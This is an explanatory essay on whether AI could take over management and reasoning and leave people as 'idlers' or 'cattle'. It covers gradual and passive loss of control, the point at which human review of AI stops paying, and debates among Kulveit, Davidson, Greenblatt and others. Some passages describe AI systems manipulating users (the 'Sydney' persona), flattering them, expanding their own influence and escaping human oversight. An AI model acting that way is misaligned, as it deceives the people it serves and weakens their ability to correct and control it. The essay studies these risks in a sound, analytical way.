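# Could AI take over management and thinking, and leave people as idlers or cattle?

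## What the worry says and the terms it uses

People have handed work to machines for centuries. A newer worry is that capable artificial intelligence (AI) will also take over management and the reasoning behind it, leaving human decisions and thought with no purpose. People would then become either "idlers", with everything they need and nothing to do, or "cattle", cared for and directed by a power they cannot challenge. Convenience, competition and good service could be enough to bring about either outcome, without anyone intending it or any machine rebelling.

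The worry has two halves. One is about freedom of action, which means being able to decide and do things that make a difference to one's own life and to shared affairs. If AI systems come to run a firm, a hospital or a city budget better than the people who run them now, a manager who overrules such a system will usually make matters worse, so owners, patients and taxpayers will want the overruling to stop. After some years the manager approves whatever the system proposes, and eventually someone questions whether a manager is needed, though each step was an improvement by the measure people were already using.

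The other half of the worry concerns freedom of thought, which means forming beliefs and values by one's own judgement, without being manipulated or merely adopting another's conclusions. If AI comes to reason better than people about tax, then about symptoms, and eventually about how to vote or whom to marry, people who simply take its answers will be wrong less often than those who weigh the answers against their own opinions and sometimes prefer the opinions. Deferring then becomes sensible, but someone who defers on every question will hold mostly true beliefs without having formed any of them by their own judgement.

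Both halves of the worry depend on human abilities becoming "unnecessary", but people don't necessarily lose an ability, or the right to use it, when it no longer improves the result. Cars made walking unnecessary for many journeys, and people still walk. For the loss to occur, something else must happen: firms that skip human approval drive out firms that wait for it, people stop bothering to use the ability, or whoever runs the systems stops asking them. Much of the disagreement is about this extra step. The rest is about value, because people who think a life should be one's own will see a loss even if every decision improves, whereas those who care only about good results may see none.

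A person can lose either freedom and keep the other. A prisoner can still think freely, and a citizen with full voting rights can cast every vote as a chatbot advises. Still, people who cannot judge for themselves are less able to check whoever manages them, and making no decisions gives people little practice in judging.

### A day as an idler and a day as cattle

Idlers are people who have all they need but no part in work or decisions that matter. Imagine Ruth, who lives in a country where AI systems run the companies and most of the ministries, and where every adult gets a generous share of the proceeds. She swims in the morning and then goes to a pottery class. After lunch she sits on the neighbourhood planning committee, which discusses a new footbridge for an hour and then approves the planning system's design. It has approved every design for six years, because the designs are good.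 In the evening she cooks for friends. Nobody has told Ruth what to do all day, and she and her fellow citizens could vote next month to run things differently, but if she had stayed in bed, nothing would have changed outside her own circle.

"Cattle" here means people who are looked after and directed by a power they cannot check, even if it treats them kindly. Imagine Paul, who works long shifts in a care home, washing and lifting residents who are glad to see him. A system wakes him at a time that suits his sleep record, plans his meals, and tells him which resident to visit next and for how many minutes. It chose his flat, and when he asked to move to the coast, it refused because it predicted he would be lonelier there. It was probably right, and Paul is healthier than his father was at the same age. He can write to an appeals office to contest a decision, but the same system answers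 him.

Ruth is an idler, but she can still vote. Paul counts as cattle even though he works fifty hours a week at a job that matters a good deal. If Ruth's country abolished its elections and put nothing in their place, she would be both an idler and cattle, though her daily life might not change. Political philosophers in the republican tradition call what Paul lacks "non-domination". They hold that a person is free only if nobody has unchecked power over that person's choices, so on their view Paul is unfree however well he is treated.

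### Neighbouring fears

Nobody kills Ruth or Paul, and nobody stages a coup in their countries. Their situation differs from two better-known fears, that AI will wipe people out and that it will seize power by force. Those fears are usually called "loss of control". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, defines loss of control in its release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) as a state of affairs in which an AI system acts by itself and people have no dependable way to steer it, limit it or shut it down. In Ruth's country the off switch may work well, but her neighbours don't want to press it.

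The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, distinguishes between active and passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. In passive loss of control, wide adoption of AI undermines human control because people rely too much on it for decisions and other important functions of society. The worry that people will become idlers or cattle is mostly about passive loss, though this could become as hard to undo as active loss.

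Unemployment, in the sense of lost income, is a separate problem. A payment like Ruth's can replace a wage, but it cannot give her a part in decisions. Paul has no part in them either, although he has a job. Bengio and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their survey, which covers jobs and wages in one section and human autonomy in the next.

### Words for handing things over

Delegation means giving a task or a decision to someone or something else, with or without the power to take it back. Having that power matters more than the size of the task. A family that lets an accountant handle all its money can dismiss the accountant, as long as someone in the family can still tell when the accounts look odd. People increasingly delegate to AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out many steps towards a goal by themselves. Algorithmic management means using software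 to assign, monitor, rate or discipline workers, as with Paul's timed visits.

Delegation can affect the mind in several ways. Cognitive offloading is the use of an outside aid for a particular mental task, as when a shopkeeper adds up the day's takings on a calculator. The shopkeeper knows what they need to add up and why, and would notice a total ten times too large.

Suppose an employee tells a chatbot about a miserable month at work, and it drafts a resignation letter that gives reasons for leaving. If the employee had already decided to leave and only wanted help with the wording, this is offloading again. If the employee instead finds the draft convincing and sends it without asking whether the reasons are true or are the employee's own, this is cognitive surrender, even if the letter is word for word the same. Cognitive surrender means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little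 or no scrutiny.

Deskilling concerns the abilities people have left after relying on a tool. A driver who has followed a satnav for ten years and cannot cross town when it fails has lost an ability through lack of use. The term also covers a driver who learned with the satnav on and may never have had the ability. Deskilling can happen without any surrender of judgement, as it can with calculators, and a person can surrender their judgement over a single letter without losing any skill.

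Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite signs that it is wrong, as when the driver follows the satnav past a notice that the road is closed. Surrender can happen without any sign of error, and even when the advice is excellent, as the chatbot's advice to resign might be.

Situational disempowerment happens to one person on one occasion, when something moves their beliefs, value judgements or actions away from the facts or from their own values. Gradual disempowerment happens to people in general, who lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces them there.

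### Butler's domestic animals and Forster's Machine

The comparison with livestock is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler. Osborne notes in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise* that the letter later went into Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) as the "Book of the Machines".

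Butler applied the new theory of evolution to engines and clocks. He argued that because people keep improving machines and giving them more power to regulate themselves, machines will over the ages become the superior race, and man will be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He thought people would be comfortable under this arrangement, because people on the whole treat the animals they need kindly, and machines would need people to fuel and repair them and to build new ones. Butler's humans are therefore cattle rather than idlers, since they still have plenty of work to do.

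The letter is partly a joke, with its talk of a fertile union between two steam engines, but its reasoning has a weak point that still matters. Butler expected machines to treat people well because they would need them, yet he allowed that machines might one day reproduce without help, which would remove that reason. He proposed destroying every machine at once. If readers replied that this was impossible, he took this as proof that their servitude had already begun.

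*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) also describes idle people. They live alone in identical underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies food, music, baths and conversation at the press of a button. Vashti gives a ten-minute lecture on Australian music, listens to a lecture on the sea, eats, talks to friends, takes a bath and summons her bed. She then looks back over the day for ideas and finds hardly any. A celebrated lecturer warns his audience against first-hand ideas and recommends tenth-hand ones. Vashti also counts as cattle, because a Central Committee decides who may become a parent and threatens her son with death after he finds his own way to the surface.

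Forster's main addition to Butler is an account of how dependence on the Machine becomes irreversible. Each year, the people who serve the Machine know their own duties better and their neighbour's duties less, until nobody alive understands the whole. Faults appear in the music, and people complain and then get used to them. When the beds stop arriving, the committee in charge of repairs admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. Nobody can repair it, and the people who depend on the Machine die when it stops. No one causes this deliberately, and the narrator does not blame even the Central Committee, which announced changes that a wider pressure had already made irresistible.

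### How official assessments frame it

Official lists of AI risks now include a sober version of what Butler and Forster imagined. Bengio and colleagues list "risks to human autonomy" among the systemic risks, which come from the wide use of capable AI across society and the economy. They describe autonomy as self-rule, in which a person can choose goals that fit their own values and act on them. It involves authenticity, which is having values and motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulation, and agency, which is the opportunity, ability and freedom to carry out one's choices. Competence, in the sense of understanding, planning and self-regulation, supports both.

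Authenticity is close to freedom of thought, and agency to freedom of action. Agency is narrower than freedom of action, though, because a person can carry out every private choice, as Ruth does, and have no effect on shared affairs. Bengio and colleagues also collect evidence mostly about individuals, such as emotional dependence on chatbots and a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at finding tumours unaided after some months of AI support. They do raise the possibility that many small losses of autonomy could add up across economic, political and social systems until society as a whole changes, but they call it highly speculative.

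The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses its terms more loosely in its preliminary report of July 2026. It puts "autonomy" in the title of one of its seven groups of findings, beside cultural flourishing and child safety, but does not define it. The findings in that group are mainly about neglected languages, harm to children, and dependence on AI companions. Other parts of the report address the worry more directly. The panel warns that AI can undermine critical thinking when it replaces a learner's mental effort, lists freedom of thought among the rights that election deepfakes affect, and observes that countries relying on foreign models may lose practical control over standards and safeguards. It judges that the evidence on autonomy itself is still emerging. Researchers have snapshots of use and harm but poorly understand how individual habits turn into effects on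 a whole society.

The central warning on the panel's web page for the *Preliminary Report* is about safeguards, which it says cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, rather than about autonomy. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres came closer to the collective side of the worry. He warned that if AI keeps advancing before countries agree on common rules, governments and citizens will lose influence over where it leads (UN News, 2026).

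Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected that the panel defines AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it. The objection also applies to the word "cattle". The power that Paul cannot check may well be the company or ministry that owns his system, and saying that "AI" directs him leaves out the owner.

Writers hold five competing views on how far this will go. Some expect competition to push people out of decisions whether they like it or not. Others, in a tradition that goes back to Kant and Tocqueville, expect people to hand over their thinking willingly. Republican critics hold that even a kind and competent AI ruler would leave people unfree. Defenders of delegation reply that it frees people for better things. Sceptics expect people and institutions to keep control. They disagree on four questions: whether relying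 on AI weakens independent thinking; whether people do let AI judge, choose and form opinions for them; whether present systems can do the work of management, and where they are already in charge; and whether people can limit or reverse the handover of decisions to AI.

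## The view that competition will push people out of decisions

On this view, people lose control through a long series of sensible choices, without ever choosing to lose it. Suppose a haulage firm lets AI plan its routes to make them shorter. A rival lets AI plan the routes, hire the drivers and set the prices, and soon undercuts the first firm, which must do the same or close. Nobody at either firm wanted to push people out of the business. A director who objects can delay the change, but if the delay costs enough, customers and investors will move to a firm whose directors don't object.

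*Gradual Disempowerment* by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) gives the fullest version of the argument and extends it from firms to governments and culture. It concludes that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

### Earlier versions

Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor who killed three people with home-made bombs, described the same drift in a manifesto that The Washington Post published in 1995. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted the passage in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), a Wired magazine essay. Joy condemned the bombings but saw some merit in the reasoning. Kaczynski expected people to accept more and more machine decisions because these gave better results, without deliberately handing over power. Eventually, running society would become too complicated for people,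 and turning the machines off would "amount to suicide".

The passage also covers a future in which humans keep control of the machines, but only a small elite holds it and no longer needs anyone else's labour. If the elite were kind, it would keep everyone fed and occupied with harmless hobbies. Kaczynski thought these people might be happy but would have the status of domestic animals. Writers on the subject still disagree about whether power would pass to machines or to a few owners.

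Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, suggested how the drift might work in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). Machine learning is good at improving whatever people can measure, which may differ from what they want. A police force could use it to reduce reported crime without preventing crime. As more institutions got better at improving such figures, people would find it harder to see what was going wrong or to change course. Christiano also described AI systems that learn to expand their own influence and eventually cause a sudden breakdown. Kulveit and colleagues first summarised the essay as a case against sudden disempowerment, but David Duvenaud, a co-author, later agreed that the summary needed correcting.

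Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), used the word "enfeeblement" for what happens to people if organisations keep handing tasks to AI to stay competitive. People with no economic role have little reason to gain knowledge or skills, so they become less able to take the tasks back.

### Why societies have looked after people

Kulveit and colleagues offer two reasons why economies, states and cultures give people roughly what they want. People act deliberately to influence these systems, such as by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and the systems need people to run them. The authors think this need may matter more, although it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. Even a dictator who ignores elections needs people to staff the secret police, and those people can refuse orders.

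People can buy things mainly because someone pays them to work. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century. If AI does the work instead, most of that money stops going to workers, and companies have less reason to make what workers would have bought. Competition between firms is one of several pressures to replace workers with AI. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert needs years of training. Employers must also meet minimum wages and pay social security contributions, while few comparable rules apply to AI. Once students and companies expect AI to take over a skill, they stop investing in that skill, which makes the takeover more likely.

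Rising pay would not prove that people were safe. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages grow for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. The Yale economist Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. People may still do some work, but labour's share of GDP falls towards zero. Workers need not be poor, because wages can hold up while the rest of the economy grows far larger, but almost nothing in the economy would depend on them.

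*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that teams of humans and AI assistants will outcompete unaided workers before AI agents compete on their own. If the assistants shift their users' judgements, important work could drift away from human values while people still appear to be doing it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, through shares or state payments, but have less say in economic decisions. The life of Ruth, the swimmer with a seat on the planning committee, resembles this. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford food or land because AI-run businesses outbid them, or they live like farm cattle, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence".

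Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Following the historian Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence pushed rulers to provide schools and extend political rights. A government that taxed AI profits and policed its streets with machines would need much less from its citizens. It could also predict protests and stop them early. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and how to interpret existing ones. A government that preferred slower human officials would risk falling behind its neighbours.

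Culture has also depended on people, since an idea could spread only through human minds, and one that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now produce and pass on ideas themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported on them, and these texts entered the training data of later models. Even models from other companies could then adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting. It did little harm, but it spread partly because machines reproduced it so easily.

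People might hope to use one of these systems to repair another. If wages disappear, for instance, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this shifts the burden onto the state. Citizens would depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on them for money. Companies with large AI profits could also spend some of them on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Each time people lost influence, they would be less able to resist losing more.

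### Owners and governments with less reason to care

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) focus on the motives of those in power. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of some governments with large oil or mineral revenues to neglect their people. They argue that AI that can do all the work would put every government and large company in a similar position, because their income would no longer depend on healthy, educated workers. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that became part of the series, adds that the same change would make existing powers more effective and harder to dislodge.

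Drago and Laine describe how this might happen in an office. They imagine an AI system in 2030 that works 20% faster and 10% better than a junior analyst and costs $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the analyst. At first, most firms would keep their staff but hire fewer graduates, then almost none. A recession would later give them a reason to dismiss the remaining juniors. As the systems improved, firms would replace managers in the same way, until only the top executives were left to give directions. A few boards might eventually replace them as well. Drago and Laine call that last step their most speculative, and accept that regulation, unions and sceptical investors could slow the process.

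The oil comparison supports the argument less well than its users suggest. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which urges governments to tax AI use before they lose the incentive, describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Saudi Arabia comes closer to the kindly version of the worry, since the state has long provided public jobs and cheap fuel to citizens who cannot vote out their rulers. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions can evidently survive large revenues that citizens did not earn, although Norway still needs its workers and a fully automated country would not.

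### When human review stops paying

A simple calculation shows how a firm could remove people from decisions without holding any view about human freedom. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *q* the share of its errors that a human reviewer catches, *L* the cost of an error and *c* the cost of one review. On average a review saves *e* × *q* × *L*, so it pays only if

*e* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

The figures below are an illustration and do not describe any actual firm. Each review costs $20.

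| AI error rate (*e*) | Share of errors caught (*q*) | Cost of an error (*L*) | Average saving per review | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | $1,000 | $50 | Yes |
| 1% | 0.5 | $1,000 | $5 | No |
| 1% | 0.5 | $1,000,000 | $5,000 | Yes |
| 10% | 0.1 | $1,000 | $10 | No |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | $1,000,000 | $10 | No |

If a $20 review catches half of the errors and $1,000 is at stake, it costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below 4%. Firms would therefore stop using human reviewers first for small, frequent, easily corrected decisions, such as refunds, stock orders and delivery times. They would keep reviewers much longer for million-dollar decisions, provided a $20 check was enough. If a proper check took a lawyer several days and cost $6,000, it would cost more than the $5,000 it saved. Delay adds to the cost, so a firm whose rivals decide in seconds pays more for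 each review than the reviewer's wages.

The fourth row shows what happens if *q* falls. The AI is no better than in the first row, but the reviewer catches one error in ten instead of half, and the review is no longer worthwhile. *q* may well fall as AI improves, because the remaining errors will tend to be the ones people find hardest to see, and reviewers with little to correct may lose the skill. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee it closely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, adds that reviewers have little reason to object if they cannot follow the work and know they may lose their jobs for slowing it down. None of them estimates *q*, though the argument depends heavily on it.

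Reviewers can also do harm. Suppose the AI gets 1% of decisions wrong and each mistake costs $1,000. A reviewer who catches half of those errors but also overturns 1% of the correct decisions saves the firm an average of $5 per decision and loses it $9.90, so the firm would do better without the review even if it were free.

The formula counts only losses to whoever pays for the review. If a benefits office wrongly stops a disabled man's payments, he may lose his home, while the office loses nothing unless he appeals. His loss adds little to the office's *L*, so the office may drop the review even though society would gain from keeping it. Legislators could raise *L* by making the office compensate him, or they could require a review regardless of cost.

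### Honest AI advisers

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised an objection in a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the online forum LessWrong. He argued that if engineers learned to make each AI system serve its own user faithfully, at little extra cost, people could ask their AI where things were heading. If it told them they were about to lose all influence, they would ask what they could do about it, and it would help them, perhaps by negotiating with other people's AIs.

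Duvenaud conceded that the paper had not directly addressed this, but replied that even loyal advisers might fail to solve a collective problem. If several small states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might end the race, or they might compete to commit to threats first. Duvenaud also imagined monkeys whose forest lies next to a human city. Some monkeys have human representatives who argue for them sincerely, but these representatives cannot create wealth as well as humans who work for themselves, and they gradually lose influence. Companies bid up the price of the forest. Eventually even the monkeys with investments have to sell, and then go broke paying rent.

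Duvenaud is not sure that the comparison holds, and says much depends on whether collective problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter. Greenblatt's objection is strong against the idea that people would slide into helplessness without noticing, since one honest adviser could tell them. It is weaker where everyone sees the danger but whoever stops first would fall behind competitors.

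People might also prefer not to hear the warning. Steve Byrnes, another participant in the LessWrong discussion, proposed a half-serious "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which says that an AI that satisfies the preferences of unwise people will not make them wise. Someone who would rather not question a cherished belief will get an AI that leaves it alone. Byrnes also argued against this law, saying that developers could build AI to favour the preferences people would endorse on reflection. But such an AI would be steering its users, who would not be fully in control.

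In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most detailed critique from 2025, Tom Davidson asks how the most powerful people could lose power. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI. If their leaders had truthful AI advisers, the advisers would warn them, and the leaders would be few enough to make a deal. Davidson therefore finds the story convincing only if the AI does not faithfully serve people or a small group of humans stays in charge. He also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, because an AI that was more competent than people and served them well might give them more effective control over their situation.

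In reply, Kulveit asked whom the AI would serve. If the American government's AI systems served the state as an institution, the president and officials would end up approving whatever the systems proposed. If the systems served the president personally, the country would be moving toward dictatorship. People can also keep formal power after losing real control. Britain's tax authority, for example, still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has hardly any say over how it is raised or spent.

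Another participant in the same exchange objected that British kings had not lost their power quietly. Charles I was beheaded, and Parliament drove out James II. If British history is the precedent, AI would have to take power by force somewhere before others gave way peacefully, which is much closer to the familiar fear of a violent takeover. The objection weakens Kulveit's example, but it doesn't settle whether officials who rely on AI for every draft and forecast would still be making the decisions.

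In the original critique, Davidson also tried to build the strongest case against his own view. He imagined a world of about 20 leading AI companies whose customers prefer flattery to hard truths, so truthful AI gradually becomes rare and the warnings stop. He found the story more convincing than he had expected, but still thought it unlikely. He guessed that if AI did serve people faithfully, everyone losing power would be about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims.

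### Owners, taxes and laws

Davidson expects the income from AI to go to the human owners of capital, even if wages disappear. If AI systems earned wages, competition among them might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that. Competition gives owners no reason to give up their property, because they can let AI run a company unsupervised and still collect the profits.

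The argument from competition has a serious gap. It explains why a firm might stop asking people to make decisions, but not why people would stop owning firms. By itself, it better supports a future in which shareholders are idle and people without shares depend on them or on the state than one in which no human has any power.

Kulveit replied that property is less secure than it looks. Owners can struggle to keep their share of an economy that technology is rapidly transforming. The English landed aristocracy owned most of the country's wealth before the industrial revolution but still lost ground to entrepreneurs. Property rights also depend on the state to enforce them. Davidson saw nothing new in that, since people already rely on the state. Another participant answered that a worker who loses savings can still earn, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension may go hungry. In an economy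 without wages, nearly everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

In *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen expects "checks and balances forever". He argues that people were never collectively in control, and that individuals have always been at the mercy of any society that united against them, though societies rarely do. He thinks cheap copies of AI models should spread ownership widely, and he sees no reason to think that AIs in China and America would collude against humans.

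Mowshowitz answered that the argument needs no collusion. Even if every person and company had a powerful AI that obeyed only its owner, he argued, each would feel pressure to let it act alone, because owners who insisted on approving every move would lose to those who didn't. He also added a premise that the paper left unstated, that many AIs will end up acting independently of any owner. He is right that Cowen was attacking a claim the paper does not make. But the argument depends heavily on the added premise, which competition only partly supports, since an AI can act without supervision and still send its earnings to an owner.

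Owners and voters could also agree on limits. Kulveit and colleagues suggest compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, progressive taxes on AI revenue and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They expect most limits on AI to buy time rather than solve the problem. Companies have a strong reason to evade a rule that sharply cuts their profits, and a country that adopts such a rule alone may fall behind those that do not. In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit compares appeals to state regulation to a shell game, because they move the problem to the state without explaining what would keep the state responsive to people.

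That answer is weaker than it may seem. Citizens have often restrained governments that had strong reasons to ignore them, and a law passed while workers still matter could outlast the conditions that produced it. A law that works only if every major country keeps it poses a harder problem.

### Earlier automation and public resistance

Human influence has survived earlier waves of automation, and labour's steady share of American GDP suggests that workers found new roles as machines took over old ones. Kulveit and colleagues accept this history but say that earlier machines took over only narrow tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person still has to know which sum to do. AI may be able to do both, which would leave displaced workers no higher task to move into. In *Post AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (February 2026), Kulveit complains that most economic models of a world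 with such AI assume that the basic structure of society will stay the same. This criticism applies to reassuring forecasts, but it is not itself evidence for gloomy ones.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual accounts include the effects that speed up the loss of human influence but leave out those that would slow it, such as organised resistance. He thinks the mere expectation of advanced AI could set off major social conflict before the technology arrives, and that the outcome might be a reversal or a sudden change of course. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

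Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, so the charge is too strong. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to sway politics, and that AI surveillance would make protest less effective. But they describe these pressures in general terms. One critic in the LessWrong discussion asked for a concrete story, even a caricature, in which each step was believable and power ended up with AI instead of with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. The critic could not see, for example, what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to feed people instead of building more machines.

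How much resistance could achieve would depend on its timing. Davidson thinks a gradual process would give people time to understand it and respond, with help from AI. Mowshowitz warns that "gradual" might mean a few years and that some steps, such as releasing a powerful model for anyone to copy, cannot be undone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both meaningful influence and every realistic way of getting it back. A country's citizens could go without meaningful influence for years and still be able to regain it, as long as they could organise, win an election and find enough people able to run what the machines had been running.

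## The view that people will hand over their thinking willingly

Some writers think convenience alone can make people dependent on AI, even where no competitor threatens them and no ruler gives them orders. They doubt that a country that wanted its decisions back from machines would have enough people who could still make them, or enough who cared to. A retired teacher has no rivals to keep up with, but may still let an AI system plan the week, pick a doctor and explain what to think about the news, because that is easier. The system need not be brilliant. Graeff (2026), in *The AI Bargain*, expects AI to be "just good enough that we won't give it up".

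### Kant's cattle and Tocqueville's flock

In his 1784 essay *What is Enlightenment?*, Kant described a condition he called tutelage, in which people cannot use their own understanding without someone else's direction. He called it self-incurred when they have enough reason but lack the courage to use it. He thought laziness and cowardice kept most adults in this condition for life. Kant imagined one of them saying "I need not think, if I can only pay," and relying on a book for understanding, a pastor for conscience, and a physician for decisions about diet.

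Kant aims his comparison with cattle mostly at the guardians, who first make their "domestic cattle" dumb, then make sure the placid creatures dare not take a step alone, and finally show them how dangerous walking would be. In the German original, the device that holds the creatures is a wheeled frame for infants learning to walk, so the image mixes livestock with toddlers. Another translation, *An Answer to the Question*, has "leading-strings" instead. The toddler matters to the argument because Kant believed that people would learn to walk after a few falls.

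Kant was more hopeful than many who share his worry that people will let others think for them. He thought that individuals rarely stop doing this, because they grow fond of it, but that a public free to argue in print would almost certainly enlighten itself. A few independent thinkers, including some of the public's own guardians, would spread the habit of thinking for oneself.

He also thought that the danger of thinking for oneself was small. That was plausible in religion, his main subject, where a layman had little reason to believe that the pastor knew better. It is less plausible where the guardian does know better. If an AI system diagnosed illness more accurately than any doctor, a patient who ignored it might be seriously harmed and learn nothing from the mistake.

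Kant argued that people may put off their own enlightenment for a while but may not renounce it for later generations. By that standard, an adult who lets a chatbot choose a pension does little wrong, but a generation that stopped teaching its children to judge for themselves would wrong them.

Kant's guardians were mostly private advisers and clergy. In *What Sort of Despotism Democratic Nations Have to Fear*, a chapter of *Democracy in America* (1840), Tocqueville gave the role to the state. He expected democracies to produce guardians rather than tyrants. A mild and orderly government would foresee people's needs, arrange their pleasures and manage their main concerns. It would resemble a parent, but would keep its citizens in childhood instead of preparing them for adulthood. Eventually it would reduce a nation to "a flock of timid and industrious animals", with the government as shepherd.

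Tocqueville's flock is industrious, so his citizens are cattle rather than idlers, much like Paul with his fifty hours a week in the care home. Tocqueville thought people wanted both to be led and to stay free, and would satisfy both wishes by electing their guardians. He feared the loss of freedom in small matters more than in great ones, because small matters come up every day. People who never decide anything small would lose the habit of deciding and then choose their rulers badly. He doubted that such a system could last, and expected citizens either to create freer institutions or to submit to a single master.

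Tocqueville observed that even Roman emperors lacked the information and administration to direct every private life, and AI could supply both. But a government's rules are binding, while people can ignore a chatbot's advice or try another chatbot. His argument therefore applies most easily to cases like Paul's, where the system that gives the advice also controls the flat.

### From convenience to dependence

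An example illustrates the modern argument. Hana used to read the candidates' leaflets before each local election and argue about them with her brother. One busy spring, she asks a chatbot which candidate best fits her values, and it gives a sensible answer. She does the same at the next four elections. By then she no longer knows what the council spends its money on, so she cannot tell whether the recommendation is any good. To decide for herself again, she would have to study council budgets for several weekends. When the town holds a referendum on its water supply, she asks the chatbot without first looking into the question herself.

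Some of these steps follow from others by logic, and some depend on how people behave.

| Step | What follows by logic | What needs evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Each delegation makes sense by itself | If only the result counts and the AI's answer is better or cheaper, delegating wins | How often the answer really is better |
| Practice stops | Hana gets no practice from a choice she does not make | Whether she practises in some other way |
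| She can no longer check the answer | Nothing | How fast judgement fades, and which answers need it |
| Taking the decision back becomes costly | If she has lost the ability, she must relearn it | How long relearning takes, and who can still teach her |
| The next delegation comes more easily | If her judgement has got worse and the AI's has not, she gains more by delegating | Whether the habit spreads to unrelated decisions |

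People can end up worse off by handing work to AI even if each decision to do so is sensible. Suppose a shop owner lets an AI system write letters to suppliers, which saves ten minutes a letter. Skipping one letter doesn't noticeably weaken the owner's skill. But after 500 letters, the owner has saved about 83 hours and can no longer negotiate in writing, and relearning would take 200 hours.

However, the owner has to spend those 200 hours only if the skill is needed again. As long as the AI stays cheap, available and honest, the owner loses no money or time by lacking the skill. Much of the case against convenience is therefore an argument for keeping the skill as insurance, and its strength depends on how likely the AI is to fail, get worse or start serving someone else. But people who value their own thinking for its own sake will see the lost skill as a loss immediately.

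The Council on AI Ethics takes the second position. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, set up this group of 19 scholars and practitioners in February 2026. The council's founding statement, *Offloading Ourselves* (2026), accepts that when time is short, AI may look like the best or only option for any single task, and that people can hardly blame themselves or others for choosing it.

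Brian Boyd, who wrote the statement with help from two other members, asks readers to imagine thanking a teacher for a wise lecture and then learning that ChatGPT wrote it. Even if the lecture was excellent, the teacher missed the hours of reflection that go into preparing one. That reflection changes teachers and makes them worth listening to.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that people will lose the ability to check AI's work. People can judge many kinds of work they cannot do themselves. A diner who has never cooked can tell that a steak is burnt, and a passenger who cannot drive can tell that the taxi has stopped in the wrong street. However, a mistake in a tax ruling or a diagnosis may stay hidden for years.

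The council quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who sees a hard problem for education. Teachers would have to train people to check work in fields those people never mastered, while AI keeps them from gaining that mastery. In 2024 Mollick wrote an optimistic book about working with AI, but by late 2025 he thought newer systems were turning users from collaborators into "supplicants" who receive a finished product.

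Kulveit and colleagues argue that young people may also stop learning skills they expect AI to take over. In the student essay *AI's Catastrophic Risk Isn't Rogue Machines, It's Cognitive Surrender*, Liu (2026) compares learning to a bet whose odds AI worsens, but concedes that people also learn out of curiosity or love of a craft, which don't depend on pay.

A study of professional Go players offers some support for that. According to *How AI Is Stealing Our Autonomy*, it found that they came up with new strategies when they faced a program that conventional play could not beat. But people play Go because they enjoy it and want to win. Hana never read council budgets for pleasure, and most of the judgements that citizens, patients and parents have to make are more like reading a budget than playing Go.

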